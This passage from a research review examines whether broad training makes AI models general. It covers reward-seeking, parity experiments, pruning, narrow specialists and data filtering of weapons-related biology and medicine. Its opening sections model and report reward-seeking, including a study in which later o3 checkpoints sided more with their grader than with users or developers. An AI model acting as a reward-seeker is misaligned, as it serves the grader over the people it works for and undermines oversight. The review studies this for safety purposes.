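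With a single environment, the odds of using the trick grow by a factor of 1.01^2000, or about 440 million, and the odds of reward-seeking by 1.005^2000, or about 21,000, so the trick ends up far more likely. With ten environments and the same total training, each trick is reinforced for only 200 steps, and its odds grow by a factor of about 7. Reward-seeking is reinforced for all 2,000 steps, so its odds still grow by a factor of 21,000. Even if those odds started a thousand times lower than each trick's, they would end about three times higher.

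The same calculation applies to useful general strategies, such as checking one's work or reading error messages carefully. Training on varied tasks favours any behaviour that helps across many of them, so developers cannot expect it to favour only the traits they want.

The example assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others. If it carried over only as well as abilities did in Xi and colleagues' experiments, at about 8%, the 1,800 steps in other environments would be equivalent to 144 steps in a given environment. Combined with the 200 steps in that environment, they would multiply the odds of reward-seeking by less than 6, and each trick would remain much more likely than reward-seeking. How strongly breadth favours reward-seeking therefore depends on how well reward-seeking transfers, and it may transfer much better or worse than a skill such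 as online shopping.

*Physics of RL* presents a separate toy model that leads to the same hypothesis. In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough. The diversity required, plotted against the initial probability of reward-seeking on logarithmic scales, is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required diversity by roughly the same factor.

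Variety can also remove unwanted strategies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Levels with the coin elsewhere would have penalised this habit. Similarly, an agent cannot rely on BabyAI's action lists if it trains at the same time in environments that lack them. But adding environments does not penalise reward-seeking in the same way, because a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will do well in every environment.

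Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can produce reward seeking in practice. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

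The two results may differ because of the models, the amount of reinforcement learning or the kinds of task used. Reward-seeking grew during reinforcement learning in at least one model, but neither study compared narrow with varied training at the same compute, so they don't show that variety caused the growth. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same number of steps in, say, 10, 1,000 and 100,000 environments, then measure both their reward-seeking and their abilities in environments none had seen.

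## Can a strong specialist be trained on narrow data?

Every language model in the post-training experiments had already learned from a broad collection of text, so those results can't show whether a strong specialist needs that breadth. To test this, researchers have trained models without that breadth, using artificial puzzles, records of programming work or text from before 1931. Some have also tried making a specialist by training a general model first and then cutting it down.

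### A task that networks could not learn alone

In Michaud and colleagues' puzzle, the hard task and the four easy ones it combines all involve parity, which is whether a set of binary digits contains an even or an odd number of ones. The network's input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few, the control bits, select the task, and the rest, the task bits, contain the data. Each easy task uses its own fixed positions among the task bits, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones there is odd and 0 if it is even. When several control bits are on, the network has to give the parity of the positions for all the selected tasks together.

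A small version has two control bits and six task bits. Suppose the first easy task uses positions 1, 3 and 4, the second uses positions 2, 5 and 6, and the task bits are 110100.

| Control bits | Task | Relevant bits | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First easy task | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | Second easy task | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Combined task | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

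The combined answer is the parity of the two easy answers, so a network that can do both easy tasks has only one small step left. But the network has to learn from examples alone which positions matter.

The real experiment used 64 task bits. Each of the four easy tasks depended on 4 of them, and the hard task depended on all 16 of the bits used by the easy tasks. When every training step included 2,000 examples of each of the five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task, usually from fewer than 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task had learned it after two billion examples.

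Parity is so hard to learn because being nearly right doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still gets only half its answers right, since the missing bit is as likely to flip the answer as not. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network learns by making small changes to its weights rather than trying each choice, so it needs some sign that a change was an improvement, and for long parities that sign is extremely faint. The easy tasks split the problem into parts, so one layer can learn the four short parities and the next can combine them.

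As this explanation predicts, shallower networks did worse. With one hidden layer instead of two, only 19 of 40 networks learned the hard task, and they took much longer. Widening the single layer to match the deeper network's parameter count did not help. But even without a second hidden layer in which to combine the results, the shallow networks learned faster with the easy tasks than without them. The easy tasks must therefore also help in some other way, which Michaud and colleagues do not identify.

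The puzzle is contrived, so it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. The experiment also can't separate the effect of breadth from the effect of learning the prerequisites, because the broader training set added exactly the four tasks that the hard one was made of, and there was no comparison with four unrelated tasks. A developer who knew the prerequisites could include them and leave out everything else.

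### Skills that models learn faster together

Language tasks show a milder version of the effect. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) maps which skills help a model learn others. It links skill A to skill B if a model trained on an even mix of the two needs no more data to learn B than a model trained only on B. This is a demanding test, because half the data in the mix is for A.

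In one experiment, one model trained only on writing questions in Spanish, while another trained on equal parts of Spanish question writing, English question writing, Spanish question answering and English question answering. After the same number of steps, the second model's loss on Spanish question writing was 4.1% lower, although it had seen only a quarter as much data for that task. In another experiment, a model had to follow a chain of statements about variables. It learned the third link in 36% fewer steps when the training data also contained the first two.

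Some skills helped without being obvious prerequisites. In three-digit addition, a model needed 32% fewer training steps to learn the last digit of the sum when it was also learning the tens digit, even though the last digit doesn't depend on the tens digit.

The share of possible links that Chen and colleagues found depended on how they grouped the data. In legal text grouped by source, only 3.9% of the possible links existed, so the best way to learn one source was mostly to train on that source. Among categories of instruction task, the figure was 42.7%. In another instruction dataset, grouped by type of instruction, nearly every type was linked to every other, and sampling the types evenly improved the loss by a negligible 0.007.

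These gains are far less stark than the all-or-nothing result of the parity puzzle, perhaps partly because the models had already learned many of the prerequisites in pretraining. The target skill could also be learned alone, just more slowly, which wouldn't stop a developer with plenty of data in one field from training a specialist.

### Cutting a general model down

If broad training is the easiest way to acquire a skill, a developer could train broadly and then keep only the part of the network the skill needs. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Pruning removes components, such as neurons, from the trained network. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the large one's output probabilities.

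To decide what to prune, they estimated how much the loss on the chosen task would change if a component's weights were all set to zero:

score = | Σ (∂L/∂θ_i) · (−θ_i) |

Here θ_i is one of the component's weights, and ∂L/∂θ_i is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5 and −0.2, with rates of −0.04 and 0.1. Removing it would raise the loss by about 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The method removes the components with the lowest scores first. A short period of further training on the chosen task then recovers some of the lost performance.

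They first tried pruning on small parity networks that had learned two separate families of tasks, aiming to keep one family and remove the other. They measured each neuron's effect directly instead of using the estimate. In many networks the two families were entangled. Even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could while preserving the first family, some ability in the second often came back with a little training. The degree of entanglement varied a lot with the random starting weights.

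An additional penalty during training solved this problem in the parity networks. It adds to the loss

λ · Σ_g √(Σ θ_i²)

where the inner sum covers the weights of one neuron, g, and the outer sum covers all neurons. The square root makes the pull towards zero equally strong however small a neuron's weights already are, so neurons that contribute little to the chosen task shrink to nothing. After 10,000 steps of training with this penalty on one family, the researchers could prune more heavily, and they could not recover the other family at any level of pruning.

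They also tested language models on predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B to various sizes and trained it further on Python. For comparison, they trained new networks of various sizes, some from scratch and some by distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models had clearly lower losses than either alternative. Pruning also worked best on a simpler problem, recognising handwritten even digits, where it was the only method that consistently reached 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

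The comparison leaves out what it took to train the general model, which favours pruning. Pruning is more efficient for someone who already has such a model, but the comparison doesn't show that a specialist trained from scratch would still do worse if it used as much data and computing power as the general model. Michaud and colleagues also did not tune the training settings, so all the language models could probably have done better.

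They found, surprisingly, that random pruning worked about as well as targeted pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring components did less damage at first than removing random ones, but further training on Python closed the gap. In one case, a model that lost half its neurons to targeted pruning returned to the original model's loss on Python, about 1.3. A model pruned at random to the same size had reached 1.301 by the same step.

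This suggests that the network does not keep its knowledge of Python in a separate set of neurons. If it did, random pruning would destroy much of that set, while targeted pruning would spare it. However, the scores correlated well with the measured effect of removal for neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but barely at all for the channels that carry information between layers (0.05). Pruning those channels by score was therefore hardly better than pruning them at random, and a better method might find more structure.

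The researchers did not test what else the pruned language models could do. A model pruned to write Python may have lost its knowledge of chemistry, or it may have kept enough to relearn it quickly, as many of the parity networks did. For anyone who wants narrow models because they are safer, testing for this matters more than measuring loss on Python, which doesn't show whether other abilities remain.

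### Where narrow training has worked

Some of the best-known AI systems are specialists trained only on data from their own domain. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and millions of games against itself. It used a separate network for each game and beat the strongest programs of the time. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest in predicting protein structures by a wide margin after training on known structures and protein sequences. GraphCast, a weather model from 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records and beat the leading conventional forecasting system on roughly 90% of the measures in its evaluation.

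In all of these problems, the input contains most of what the answer depends on. Nobody needs to know any history to play a chess position, for example. There is a clear right answer or winner, so training gets an exact signal. Data is also plentiful, either because scientists spent decades collecting it or because the system can produce its own. The designers also supplied some knowledge, such as the rules of chess and a method of searching ahead.

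Narrow data can also include the easier tasks a model needs to learn first. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and because it started out weak, its games contained simple positions and crude mistakes long before subtle ones. Protein databases contain small, simple structures along with large ones. In terms of the parity puzzle, these systems trained on the easy tasks and the hard one together, all within their own field. Their data also varied widely within that field, since the proteins came from very different organisms and the weather data from every part of the globe.

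### A coding agent trained only on coding sessions

Software engineering looks like a harder case for narrow training, because a programmer has to understand bug reports in ordinary language as well as code. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) trained models from random weights using only records of 1.76 million coding-agent sessions, about 63 billion tokens, in which agents read files, ran commands and edited programs. It tested the models on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software.

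The largest model, with 905 million parameters, solved 34 of the 91 tasks. One with 341 million solved 23, and one with 22.8 million solved 3. In one of those 3 tasks, the 22.8-million-parameter model used 25 commands and edits to fix a function that returned a reference to data instead of a copy. The bug report included a suggestion to return a copy.

Chai chose test tasks that at least three other small models had already solved, so they were relatively easy. But none of the bug reports or official fixes appeared in the training data, so the specialist did learn a fairly complicated job without general pretraining.

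Its data was less narrow than the description suggests, though. Coding agents run on large general-purpose language models, and their sessions are full of English explanations, plans and error messages. Chai did not use a teacher model's probabilities to train the small models, but they still learned from work that general models had produced. Broad training may have been necessary to create the data, even if the small models could learn from it without such training.

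Chai's experiment also didn't include a model trained on a mixture of sessions and general text, so it doesn't show whether broader data would have made the models better. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and online research, suggests that it might have. Fine-tuning that model only on agents' sessions made it worse at interacting with its tools, and mixing in general instructions throughout gave better results than training on sessions and instructions in sequence. However, ZGCM-1 already had general abilities to lose, which is an important difference from Chai's models.

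*SWE-Spot* (2026) narrowed training further, making models with 4 billion parameters experts on individual code repositories. These models outperformed open models up to eight times their size on several kinds of task. The paper presents this expertise as a complement to general coding ability, which fits the pattern of most successful specialists in language, where narrow training is added to a general foundation.

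### Models with no text after 1930

Another way to remove a subject is to train only on text from before it existed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, with cutoff years between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. These corpora are broad in many respects, with fiction, news, law and science, but they contain no computer code.

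Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, is the largest of these models with a documented test of skills that postdate its training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same design and the same amount of compute. They then asked models of both kinds to write short Python programs, giving each model a few example programs in its input and 100 attempts at every problem.

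The historical models did much worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to a program in the input. In the best example, the input contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decoded it. It copied the code and changed the plus sign to a minus. The change was only one character, but it suggests that the model could apply the idea of an inverse to a notation it had never seen before.

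In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie and its modern twin on the same 100,000 coding-agent sessions. On 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, talkie then solved 4.48% on average and the twin 5.75%, or about 20 tasks against 26. Scores varied enough from run to run that the true gap could be close to zero. After this shared fine-tuning, pretraining on the modern web gave at most a small advantage.

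Chai's results support the idea that relevant data mattered more than general background here. The 905-million-parameter model solved 34 of the 91 tasks it was tested on. Even if it had failed all the others, it would have solved 7% of the 484 tasks that Chai could grade, a higher share than either 13-billion-parameter model solved. It was about a fourteenth of their size but had seen about 17 times as many coding sessions. This comparison is only rough because the task sets and the software around the models differed.

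Outside programming, talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Some of the rest probably comes from the poor quality of the scanned text. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on standard machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

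The filter also let through some later material, and talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. It seems unlikely that much Python got through the same way, but the leaks show how hard it is to enforce a cutoff.

TypewriterLM provides weaker evidence. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the model matched the 2019 model GPT-2 XL on ARC-Challenge science questions, and takes this as a sign of nontrivial reasoning. But GPT-2 XL does little better than guessing on that test, so matching it is little evidence of reasoning.

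### General models take over a specialist field

Robotics has moved in the opposite direction, from specialists to general models. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The ten tasks ranged from playing a melody on a toy piano to loading a dishwasher. Each model got five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

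OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time on the piano, on an abacus and at fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. In one navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal on every attempt. Handling everyday objects was much harder. Across 90 attempts, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

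That test did not include specialist robot systems, but *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot software evaluation company Playground, ranks them alongside language models. In November 2026, language models held the first two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robot control. But the language models were slow and expensive to run, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks on a test with real two-armed robots, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first AI in that test to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt.

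Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, connects the first Astra's skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning, which was also visible in the 3D models it built of houses and car transmissions. OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, which may include simulated robots or similar material, so the skill could come partly from that data rather than entirely from transfer from text to movement.

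The general models may also depend on specialist parts. In the tests on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they decided what the robot should do and supervised a narrow model already trained to move it.

Robotics lacks most of the features that made narrow training work for chess and proteins. Demonstrations are expensive to collect, household tasks have no exact score, and a task may require knowledge of what a dishwasher is for. General models are likely to help most in fields like this, where there is too little task-specific data to train a specialist.

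### Many skills or one algorithm?

The pruning experiments are also relevant to whether generality comes from many separate skills or from one shared algorithm, a question Michaud and colleagues raise. A developer could move separate skills into a small specialist, so proposals to keep AI systems narrow depend partly on the answer.

Skills can share neurons without sharing an algorithm, as the parity networks show. Their two families of tasks depended on entirely different bits, so the networks had no common problem to solve, yet many neurons served both families until training with the penalty separated them. The random pruning result, in which no particular set of neurons seemed specific to Python, therefore doesn't establish a shared algorithm.

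The answer may also differ from skill to skill. Raventós and colleagues' small transformers either learned a general method or stored solutions, depending on the number of training tasks. A large language model could easily do both, using a general method for common kinds of problem and stored solutions for rare ones.

A more direct test would be to prune a large model to keep one subject, such as Python, using a method that separates skills as well as the penalty did in the parity networks, and then measure what else the model can still do. If Python survived while chemistry and law disappeared and could not be quickly relearned, the skills would be largely separate. If Python got worse whenever the others did, however carefully the researchers chose what to remove, a shared algorithm would be the better explanation. Michaud and colleagues' experiments on language models measured only performance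 on Python.

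## Removing chosen subjects from the training data

Data filtering removes chosen material before training to keep a model from gaining certain abilities, whereas pruning is meant to remove abilities a network already has. Developers have long filtered web text for quality. When they filter for safety, they aim for a model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, but is still good at everything else. Filtering experiments also help show whether the diversity of training data predicts how general a model's capabilities become, because they compare models trained on nearly the same broad data with and without one subject.

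### How a filter works

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so checking each one with a large language model would take too much computation. Filtering therefore often starts with a simpler check, such as a search for words on a list. Documents without those words go straight into the training data. A classifier, a smaller neural network trained on labelled examples, then scores each remaining document for how likely it is to concern the unwanted subject. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

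The filter can mistakenly remove a harmless document (a false positive) or keep an unwanted one (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for removal reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

An invented example with plausible rates shows how the errors add up. Suppose 1% of the 400 million documents in a corpus concern the unwanted subject. The word list flags 98% of these and 7.5% of the harmless documents. The classifier then removes 95% of the flagged unwanted documents and 10% of the flagged harmless ones.

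| | Unwanted documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 4,000,000 | 396,000,000 |
| Flagged by the word list | 3,920,000 | 29,700,000 |
| Removed by the classifier | 3,724,000 | 2,970,000 |
| Left in the training data | 276,000 | 393,030,000 |

The filter removes 93% of the unwanted documents and less than 1% of the harmless ones. But 44% of the documents it removes are harmless, because harmless documents are much more common. The 276,000 unwanted documents that remain would contain about 330 million tokens if they average 1,200 tokens each.

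If a lower threshold removed 99% of the flagged unwanted documents and 30% of the flagged harmless ones, about 119,000 unwanted documents would remain, and the number of harmless documents lost would triple to 8.9 million. No threshold could leave fewer than 80,000 unwanted documents, because the word list missed that many and the classifier only checks flagged documents.

Researchers often summarise a classifier with its F1 score:

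F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P, the precision, is the share of removed documents that are unwanted, and R, the recall, is the share of unwanted documents that are removed. The classifier in the example would have an F1 score of 0.93 on a test with equal numbers of unwanted and harmless documents. On the actual corpus, where unwanted documents are rare, the whole filter scores 0.70. A high F1 score on a balanced test is therefore a poor predictor of how much harmless text a developer will lose.

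### Removing biology related to weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of filter to models with 6.9 billion parameters. They focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can easily undo most safeguards that developers add to such models after pretraining, so the researchers tried to prevent the models from learning the dangerous material at all.

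The researchers flagged any document containing at least two of the 6,178 scientific terms on their word list. The strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text. A weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed only 4.96%. The researchers trained every model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the data for the filtered models to reach that total.

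To avoid testing hazardous knowledge directly, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Three other language models had answered 32% of these questions correctly from the answer options alone, so the researchers dropped those questions. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

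| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

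The strong filter reduced performance to the level of guessing when answers were scored separately. It removed 42% of the model's advantage over guessing on multiple-choice questions. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the model's ability to rule out implausible options.

The average score on the four general tests was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weaker one. Removing virology is unlikely to explain the weaker filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA, which suggests that differences of a point or two between these models mean little.

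General ability held up even though the filters were rather crude. The weaker filter removed, for example, a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The corpus presumably had plenty of other text about oil, basketball and software.

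The effect also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards tested alongside it. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not many in absolute terms. They expect good text on the subject to be harder to obtain than the computing power, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

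Filtering reduced performance much less when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, then gave the tested models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well. They lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and draw an answer from it, as one would expect if their general ability was intact.

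This is a serious limitation for a model that can search the web, although anyone able to find the passage could also read it without the model. The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material.

The models in this study were weak by current standards, and the unfiltered one scored only 18 points better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The study is good evidence that a filter can keep a model of this size from learning a body of facts. It is weaker evidence about practical skills, which multiple-choice questions hardly test.

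### Filtering single tokens

Filtering by whole document is imprecise, because a page about gardening may include two sentences on treating a wound. Even short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in some of its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they removed medical tokens instead and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

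To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They chose about 600 features related to medicine and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated one. Doing this for the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text in both directions because context determines whether a word like "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

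The marked tokens were filtered in two ways. Masking let the model read medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. Removal also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

The results depend on a measure of lost compute:

slowdown = C_f / C_b

C_f is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_b is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

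These factors are larger than the underlying differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For example, if loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss 19% higher.

Measuring loss also favours masking somewhat, since masking directly changes how the model is trained to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the largest models on exam questions too. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to guessing. When the models answered health questions in their own words, token filtering cut their correctness scores by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. One model, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, said that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat", and another attributed botulism to peer pressure and social media.

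As a side effect, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions, but it had no visible effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. The boundary between medicine and biology was partly a matter of definition, though. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics.

Filtering tokens preserved more biology ability than filtering documents for the same loss of medical ability, because medical text is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in these were medical, so removing them also discarded the non-medical half and still left medical passages in other documents.

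Both methods had a stronger effect on larger models. An unfiltered model gains more from medical text as it grows, and in this range of sizes that gain outweighed larger models' greater ability to learn from the few examples that slip through. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from a handful of missed passages or from examples in the prompt. Today's leading models are far larger than 1.8 billion parameters, so it is very uncertain whether the trend holds for them.

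Filtering also had to be accurate and start early. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate for a poor classifier, but it raised the loss on other subjects. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

After the same refusal training, models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, and they did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. This goes against the common worry that a model cannot learn to refuse questions on a subject it has never learned about. However, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

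### Weapons knowledge and viral genomes

Anthropic has tested removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models got the same number of examples.

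At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the model's advantage. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code and prose showed no significant drop. Stricter thresholds mainly harmed chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the filtered material. The experiment is a rather weak test of how much danger filtering can remove, because the unfiltered model was less than nine points better than guessing in the first place.

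On artificial test documents, a large model given written rules reached an F1 score of 0.96, while a much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used it to double-check the documents that the small one flagged. Surprisingly, the small classifier worked best on its own. Models trained on data filtered with both classifiers did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

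*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a DNA model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, from organisms across all domains of life. Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Genomes are easier to sort than web pages because databases label them by organism, so there is less need for a classifier to identify each one's subject.

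Leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data weakened its abilities with those viruses. ScienceBlog reports that the model did no better than chance on some tasks involving them, and that its output was effectively random when testers tried to get it to produce their proteins. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, which also makes it less useful to researchers who study those viruses to prevent disease. Later research suggests that the exclusion is a useful but not permanent safeguard.

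### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

Filtering has worked less well against unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove most sources of scientific knowledge because the precise facts it consists of appear in only a small part of the data. A model does not need such facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, and it can learn these tendencies from many kinds of text. Some examples of bad behaviour may also help a model recognise and avoid it.

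The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly judges that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) agrees, but both reviews draw on a small number of studies, so they add little independent evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that filtering out an entire field of science seems to give durable protection, while filtering out a niche topic within a field does not.

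Developers would like to remove as little as possible, but small gaps in a model's knowledge are easier to fill, probably because a model that knows the surrounding field needs only a little more information. Removing the whole field would make the gap harder to fill, but it would also take away more legitimate knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that filtering large datasets can be expensive, that filters make mistakes, and that removing text can lower the quality of what remains. It adds that web text comes in many languages and that the people or systems deciding what is harmful bring cultural biases. Whether a document is harmful can also depend on who uses it and for what, as with a paper on how a virus spreads. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier was trained only on English documents, and the researchers suspect that translation exercises caused it to make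 errors.

Filtering need not take much compute. The most demanding filter in *Deep Ignorance* added 0.83% to the compute used for training. Mistakes waste more resources, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter did not work, and then have to train the model again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes experiments on pretraining data as costly, error-prone and slow to give results.

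Developers do not always filter out dangerous subjects as precisely as these experiments did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves detection tailored to specific harms for future training runs.

### How much generality a small cut removes

The results of all these experiments are close to what coverage predicts. Models lost most of their ability in the removed subject, sometimes lost a little in the most closely related subjects, and kept the rest. If general reasoning required virology or medicine, scores on unrelated tests should also have fallen.

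A developer can therefore remove a specialised subject and keep a broadly capable model, which is a good argument for targeted filtering. Small cuts are unlikely to make a model much less general. Removing a domain that supplies 1% of the data lowers the effective number of domains by at most about 5%, so the data stays almost as diverse. Even the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* kept more than 90% of the documents, which covered nearly every other subject.

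The choice of subject may matter as much as the amount of text removed. None of these studies removed mathematics, code or explanations of basic science, which other abilities are more likely to depend on. The studies also used standard benchmarks to test general ability, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that benchmarks miss.

A model that reasons well and knows the neighbouring fields may be able to work out some of the knowledge that the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. The risk is probably greatest in the most capable models, but the largest model in the experiments that published model sizes had 6.9 billion parameters.

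## Could restricting breadth limit dangerous generality?

Filtering virology or medicine out of the training data leaves a model able to do almost everything else. Limiting general ability itself, rather than one dangerous subject, would require restricting much more. Breadth restriction means limiting the range of domains, tasks or environments in a model's training to keep it from becoming a generalist. Several researchers have argued for narrower AI, but they worry about different dangers, and most of them would not restrict the training data.

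### What the proponents would restrict

Michaud and colleagues suggest that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world, so people might find it easier to stay in control of a collection of narrow tools. They present this argument for narrow AI as more speculative than the reasons about weapons knowledge and verification.

Eric Drexler made a longer version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that developers could provide everything people want from advanced AI through many separate services, such as translation, engineering design, and help with developing new services. Together these could cover any task, but each would do a bounded job with limited time and resources. Drexler would restrict each service's job without restricting its training data. A good translation system has to know a lot about the world, and he argued that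 such knowledge is compatible with a safe, narrow task.

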